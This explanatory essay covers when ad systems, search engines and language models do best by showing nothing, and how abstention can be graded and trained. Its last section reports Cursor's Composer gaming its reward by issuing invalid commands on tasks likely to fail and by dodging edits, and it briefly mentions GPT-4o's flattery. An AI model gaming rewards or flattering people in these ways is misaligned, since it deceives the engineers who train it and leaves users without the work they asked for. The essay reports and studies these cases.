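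Suppose the first result is worth 8 and looking at the second takes effort equivalent to 0.1. With a mediocre ranking, the second result might have a 20 per cent chance of being worth 10 and otherwise be no better than the first. The expected gain from looking is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the person looks. A better ranking might cut that chance to 2 per cent and the expected gain to 0.04, so the person stops. In 2 per cent of such searches, the second result is still better, but nobody looks at it and the engine gets no evidence that it should move up.

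Ma calls this a winner's curse and proves that, in the model, everyone stops after the first result once a ranking is accurate enough. This happens even when users make no mistakes and the engine records everything correctly. The log also doesn't show why people stopped. They may have trusted the ranking enough to stop regardless of the first result, found that result so good that they had no reason to go on, or found it so poor that they gave up on the whole page. A later purchase or booking can help separate these cases, but many searches don't lead to one.

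The model treats the page as a single ranked list and leaves out AI summaries. These summaries could plausibly have a similar effect, since people who stop at the summary don't click on the pages below it, including the ones Google used to write it. Randomly swapping the top result with a lower one in a small share of searches, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel did to measure position bias, would recover some of the missing feedback but give some people a worse first result.

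## When the right output is no ad, no result or no answer

Sometimes a system serves people best by showing nothing, but engagement logs contain almost no evidence of when. If a search engine withholds a result, nobody can click on it, whether it was useless or excellent. Engineers who want a system to abstain at the right moments therefore need evidence from outside the click log. Yahoo tried human judgements of ads, Google tried warnings on poor search results, and some researchers want to grade language models so that "I don't know" scores above a wrong answer.

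### Two kinds of silence that look the same

Good abandonment happens when a page helps someone without a click. In abstention, the system shows no ad, no result or no answer, which is right only if it had nothing good to show.

| | A good output existed | No good output existed |
|---|---|---|
| **System shows an output** | Impression, often a click | Impression, sometimes a mistaken click |
| **System withholds it** | No impression, no click | No impression, no click |

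The two cells in the bottom row are identical. Engineers can log the times the system showed nothing, but those records have no outcome attached. Most ranking models aren't trained even on those records, because engineers build the training examples from impressions, as LinkedIn does, and showing nothing produces no impression.

The usual summary figures are no better guide to when an ad should be withheld. Suppose an ad system shows 1,000 ads with a 10 per cent chance of a click and 1,000 with a 1 per cent chance. It gets about 110 clicks, a click-through rate of 5.5 per cent. If it withholds the second group, it gets about 100 clicks and a rate of 10 per cent. A team judged on clicks will therefore show every ad, while a team judged on the rate will show only the ads most likely to be clicked. Neither figure measures whether the second group of ads would have been useful to the people who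 saw them.

### How sure a system should be

If a model's reward is P(click) for showing an output and 0 for withholding it, training will teach it to show something every time. Even an ad with a one in 10,000 chance of a click gives a reward of 0.0001, which is more than 0.

Abstaining pays only if a bad output costs something. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one cost h and silence be worth 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, then

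expected value of answering = p − h(1 − p)

This is above zero when

p > h / (1 + h)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, h is 4 and the system should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. An answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right has an expected value of 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1. For a question about the year a film came out, h might be 0.5 and the threshold 33 per cent.

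An invented set of 1,000 questions shows what different thresholds do when h is 4. The system is 95 per cent sure of its answer to 500 of them, 60 per cent sure for 300 and 20 per cent sure for the other 200, and these probabilities are accurate.

| Answers when p exceeds | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always) | 695 | 305 | 0 | −525 |
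| 0.5 | 655 | 145 | 40 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 475 | 25 | 220 | 375 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 695 | 0 |

Always answering gives people the most right answers but the worst total. The best of these thresholds withholds 220 right answers along with 280 wrong ones, because the system can't tell them apart. So withholding an answer that turns out to be right isn't necessarily a mistake.

To apply the rule, engineers need P(right) and h, and a click log supplies neither.

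### Code suggestions, where users can say no

Code editors come closest to learning this rule from logs, because a programmer can visibly reject a suggestion. The Tab feature in Cursor, an AI code editor, predicts the programmer's next edit and shows a preview, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model to decide when to show a suggestion and when to show nothing. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p). This is positive when p is above 25 per cent, which is the rule above with h = 1/3.

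The model that Cursor trained with this method made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before, and nearly all of the reduction was in suggestions they rejected. If they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. These are the company's own figures, and the post doesn't include any measure of whether programmers wrote better code or finished sooner.

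GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, apparently used a simpler method in 2022. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite an outside programmer's finding that Copilot scored each suggestion using 11 features and hid those that scored below 15 per cent. They guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, the threshold weighted the harm of a rejected suggestion at about 0.18 times the benefit of an accepted one. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2024) proposes a rule for Copilot that aims to save programmers' time, which is closer to user benefit than acceptance is.

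Even here, designers have to guess what a user's silence means. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It would record a rejection even if the programmer spent 11 seconds reading a long suggestion and then accepted it.

Cursor's reward also gives every withheld suggestion a 0, whether or not the programmer would have liked it. A code editor could assess these suggestions better by generating them without displaying them and comparing them with what the programmer types next. A search engine can't make this comparison because people don't write out the result they were hoping for.

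### Yahoo's model for showing no ads

Yahoo researchers tried to get the missing evidence from human judges. *To swing or not to swing* (Broder, Ciaramita and colleagues, 2008) asks when an ad system should show no ads. The same eight people described a method in a patent application, *Systems and Methods for Building a Prediction Model* (Gabrilovich, Plachouras and colleagues, 2009), which gives the example of a news story about illegal drugs in a suitcase at an airport. A system that matches keywords would pick out "suitcase" and advertise discount luggage.

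In one method, a person looks at a set of candidate ads beside a web page or search query and either marks the set as relevant or not, or rates it from zero to ten. A model then learns to predict these judgements. For each new request, the system finds candidate ads as usual but serves none of them if the set's predicted relevance is below a threshold.

Some of the model's inputs compare the ads with the page, by counting shared words or finding pairs such as "old cars" and "antique automobiles". Others compare the ads with one another. If the term is "cheap hotels" and the candidates are for cheap cars, hotel discounts and swimming pools, the system has probably failed to find a good match. One measure of this scatter is entropy:

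H = −Σ θ(w) · log θ(w)

where θ(w) is the share of the ads' wording taken up by word w. If five ads consist only of the word "cars", H is 0. If each of the five names a different animal, H is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. The system can calculate this before anyone sees an ad, so it doesn't need a click or an impression.

Bid price is a more doubtful input. Gabrilovich and colleagues treat a high bid as a likely sign of a good ad, but a scammer who takes enough from each victim can outbid an honest business. They also suggest saving effort by replacing the judges' ratings with click-through rates. Judges can rate ads that users have never seen, but clicks exist only for ads the system chose to show, so this change would bring back the original problem.

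The application reports no test of the method. It also lists alternatives to leaving the space empty, such as showing the poor ads anyway but charging less for them, or showing a general banner. Those options protect advertisers and revenue more than they protect the reader. Wang (2011) trained a model to predict how many ads to show for each query, rather than only whether to show any. This was an early form of the adaptive ad loads that Rashid and Yoganarasimhan later tested.

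An ad system can also account for the harm done by showing a bad ad. *Ad fatigue and relevance* (2009), a blog post about a workshop paper, argues that the auction should charge bad ads more if they make people look at ads less in future. Suppose an advertiser bids $1.00 per click for an ad with a 0.1 per cent chance of a click, so that showing it is worth 0.1 cents. If showing it also loses the platform 0.2 cents by making the person less likely to click on later ads, the platform earns more by leaving the space empty. According to the post, the paper shows only that ad fatigue could matter. Google's measurements of ad blindness later provided evidence that it does, though they covered lost clicks and not wasted attention.

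### Google's warnings about poor results

A search engine can show doubtful results with a warning instead of hiding them. Google started adding such warnings in April 2020, according to Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM*. The first was for searches that nothing matched very well. Google later added one for topics that are changing quickly and, in 2022, one for searches where its systems have low confidence in the overall quality of the results. The 2022 notice reads "It looks like there aren’t many great results for this search". Google stresses that people can still see the results and that the notice doesn't mean any particular result is bad.

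Google also withholds some of the short answers it displays above its links. Its example was the search "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", which has a false premise. Search Engine Land reports a 40 per cent cut in false-premise results. TechRadar's *Google has a new way of protecting you from misinformation in Search* says Google shows no short answer to such questions, whereas Search Engine Land says it ignores the part about Snoopy and answers the rest. Answering the rest is more helpful if the person wanted the date of the assassination. Neither account gives the number of good answers that were also lost, so it is hard to tell how much of the cut was an improvement.

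The best evidence on the warnings comes from an outside audit. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media and ran all of them through Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. They were looking for data voids, which are searches whose available results are scarce, unreliable or irrelevant. People who spread conspiracy theories exploit these voids by telling others to "do their own research" on an obscure phrase, as Platformer's *Google gives up on data voids* explains.

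About 1 per cent of the queries produced a warning, and at least 97.9 per cent of the warnings were about poor matches. Warnings about quality appeared for only 0.021 per cent of queries in the first round, 0.015 per cent in the second and none in the third. Robertson and colleagues suspect that Google dropped the quality warning in August 2024. The average quality of sites in its results had barely risen, from 0.782 to 0.792 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many queries that used to carry the warning still led to poor sites.

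When the quality warning was in use, it was unstable. The team repeated 301 of the queries about every four and a half hours. On average, 3.2 per cent of those with a warning had lost it by the next search, even when the results were much the same. The warning also never appeared on searches restricted with special commands, such as one limited to Infowars, a site with a quality score of 0.05.

To estimate how many warnings were missing, Robertson and colleagues trained a model on the queries and results that had received one, then applied it to the rest. It classified between 0.44 and 1.16 per cent of results pages as low-quality data voids, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. A simpler rule based only on average site quality gave an estimate of 0.63 to 0.83 per cent. The two methods gave similar estimates, but both rely on ratings of whole sites, and a poor site can have a correct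 page. The queries also came from social media posts, so the rates don't apply to ordinary searches.

Showing results with a warning provides more evidence than withholding them, because people can still click on them. But those clicks are ambiguous, since someone who opens a result under a warning may have found the one good page or may have ignored the warning. Robertson and colleagues cite experiments in which warnings generally helped people judge poor results, and one in which a warning about unknown sources slightly reduced trust in accurate ones.

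### Grading "I don't know"

Language models can also decline to answer a question, but most tests of them reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucination partly to grading. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is never below the 0 for abstaining, just as P(click) is never below the 0 for showing nothing. Of ten widely used tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details.

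Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t), which is the earlier threshold formula turned round. A threshold of 0.8 needs a penalty of 4, and one of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A abstains on the other 40, while model B guesses and gets a quarter of them right.

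| Points for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| −1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| −4 | 60 | −50 |

B scores higher than A on an ordinary test, although B gives 30 wrong answers and A gives none. If the test deducts more than a third of a point for each wrong answer, A scores higher.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, because no fixed level of caution suits both lenient and strict tests. A single model could then do best on all of them by adjusting how readily it answers. They also want to change the main tests that companies compete on, since an extra test for invented facts does little good if all the others still reward guessing.

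The proof shows what a model would do if training maximised its test score. It doesn't show how much of real chatbots' guessing comes from tests, and companies train on many other signals. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which sets its own training rewards and could penalise wrong answers even if public tests don't. A stated penalty also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. With a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, a model that is 90 per cent confident but right only 70 per cent of the time would answer, and its average score would be 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5.

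Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They divide answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", although a biography may have one false date among 50 facts and a good reply may hedge or ask a question. Every wrong answer to a given question gets the same penalty. They accept that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but consider that impractical because the harm depends on the user and the application. An arbitrary stated penalty may be good enough for comparing models, but a company deciding whether its chatbot should answer a question about medicines still has to estimate h.

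### How people rate an abstention

User ratings could in principle supply the missing penalty, but they seem to have the opposite effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that people who grade answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Meta's reward for hearts similarly worked against refusals. Both findings are weak evidence about honest abstentions, because a hedged answer still contains an answer and a refusal may have nothing to do with uncertainty.

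As an invented example, suppose people rate an answer 0.9 if they believe it, 0.1 if they notice it is wrong and 0.3 if it is "I don't know". If they notice a share d of wrong answers, the average rating of a wrong answer is 0.9 − 0.8d, which stays above 0.3 until d reaches 0.75. So unless people catch at least three quarters of the errors, a model trained on these ratings is rated higher for giving an answer it is sure is wrong than for admitting that it doesn't know. Even if people catch every error, the model gets a higher average rating by answering whenever it is more than 25 per cent sure.

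People usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they will miss many errors when they first read the response. GPT-4o's flattery showed that training may amplify a small preference for pleasing answers into a large effect.

### How well current models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models were poor at declining to answer when they should. It tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with no known answer, a false premise, missing details or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better. Further training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training focuses on.

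That result fits Kalai and colleagues' account, since reasoning training usually rewards correct final answers, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, yet the models often failed to abstain on the unsolvable ones, so ignorance doesn't seem to fully explain the failures.

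*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) suggests that size may matter more among small models. It compares two models of different sizes, up to 14 billion parameters, from each of five open model families. In four of the five, the larger model had the lower "FC rate", apparently the rate of false commitments, at every setting tested. The latest commercial models are much larger than these and newer than those in AbstentionBench, so they may abstain better than either study implies.

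Training can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers and rewarded models for abstaining. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, the model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds r, so a higher r calls for more caution. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key, however, and the paper presents everyday conversation as a future use.

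Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues' proof also covers models that search, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. Google's AI Overviews partly show how a search-based system abstains in practice. In Xu and colleagues' audit, Google showed no summary for about a third of the questions. The researchers could only check claims in the summaries that appeared, since nobody outside Google can check the summaries it withheld.

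### Producing the missing label

The most direct way to learn what an output was worth is to withhold it at random. A search engine could hide its answer box in 1 per cent of the searches where it would normally show one, and show a box in 1 per cent of those where it would normally show none, then compare how users fared with and without the box in each case. The second test is essential because a system that never shows doubtful outputs gets no evidence about them. Some users will lose a good answer or see a bad one, which may be unacceptable for medical questions.

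The comparison also needs an outcome that exists in both groups, so clicks on the answer box are no use. If the outcome is whether people later report success, and the true rates are about 60 and 62 per cent, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²

With p = 0.6 and a difference δ of 0.02, n is about 9,600. A common kind of query can easily reach that sample size, but most rare kinds cannot. The result is also an average for a kind of query, so it doesn't show whether any one abstention was right.

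Later searches are the easiest source of evidence about whether an engine was right to withhold an answer. If the person rewords the question, they probably still need an answer. If the new search leads to a long visit to a page that the engine had but left out, it was probably wrong to withhold it. But some people may simply give up and stop searching, as Li and colleagues suspected of phone users in China, so the worst failures may look like successes. Linking searches over days also means keeping more personal data for longer.

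A survey sent the next day could ask whether the person ever found what they needed. By then, they may know that the train didn't run or that the recipe failed. But the response rate would be low, probably even lower than Kuaishou's, and some people would misremember. The survey would also miss people who never discover that an answer was wrong.

Experts can judge the withheld outputs directly, as Yahoo's judges did. If they review 1,000 abstentions and find that the system withheld a good output in 150 of them, the rate of missed opportunities is 15 per cent, give or take about 2 points. Experts are slow and expensive, particularly in medicine or law, and they have to guess what the person wanted. They are the best choice for estimating how often a system errs, but are poorly suited to labelling millions of examples.

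Finally, a company can penalise its model for errors confirmed through complaints, refunds or corrections. If only a quarter of errors are confirmed, a penalty of 4 per confirmed error has an average effect of 1 and lowers the threshold from 80 per cent to 50. The company would need a penalty of 16 to restore it. The share of errors confirmed also varies by subject. People notice a wrong opening time when they reach the shop, but they may never trace a bad investment to a chatbot, so a uniform penalty would produce the lowest threshold where errors are hardest to detect.

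### When a system withholds too much

Penalising errors without counting missed opportunities makes a model abstain too often. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always says "I don't know" never makes an error. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 99, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 99 per cent. On 100 questions where its confidence is 90 per cent, it would then withhold about 90 right answers to avoid about ten wrong ones.

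The earlier derivation assumed that silence costs nothing. If it costs s, because the person needs an answer now and has nowhere else to get it, the threshold falls to

p > (h − s) / (1 + h)

With h = 4 and s = 1, the system should answer when it is more than 60 per cent sure, instead of 80 per cent. An empty ad space does the user almost no harm, but failing to answer someone who asks whether their symptoms are an emergency could do serious harm. In such cases, the best output is often a partial answer, such as advice to call a doctor.

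In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two cases in which Cursor's Composer, a model that edits code using other programs, learned to hold back. In one, Cursor's engineers originally discarded an example from training whenever Composer issued an invalid command to one of those programs. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a penalty. The engineers fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

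In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by not making one. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were presumably useful, since Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. The engineers noticed the drop through routine monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. To judge whether the new rate is right, Cursor would need to know how many of the withheld edits programmers would have wanted.
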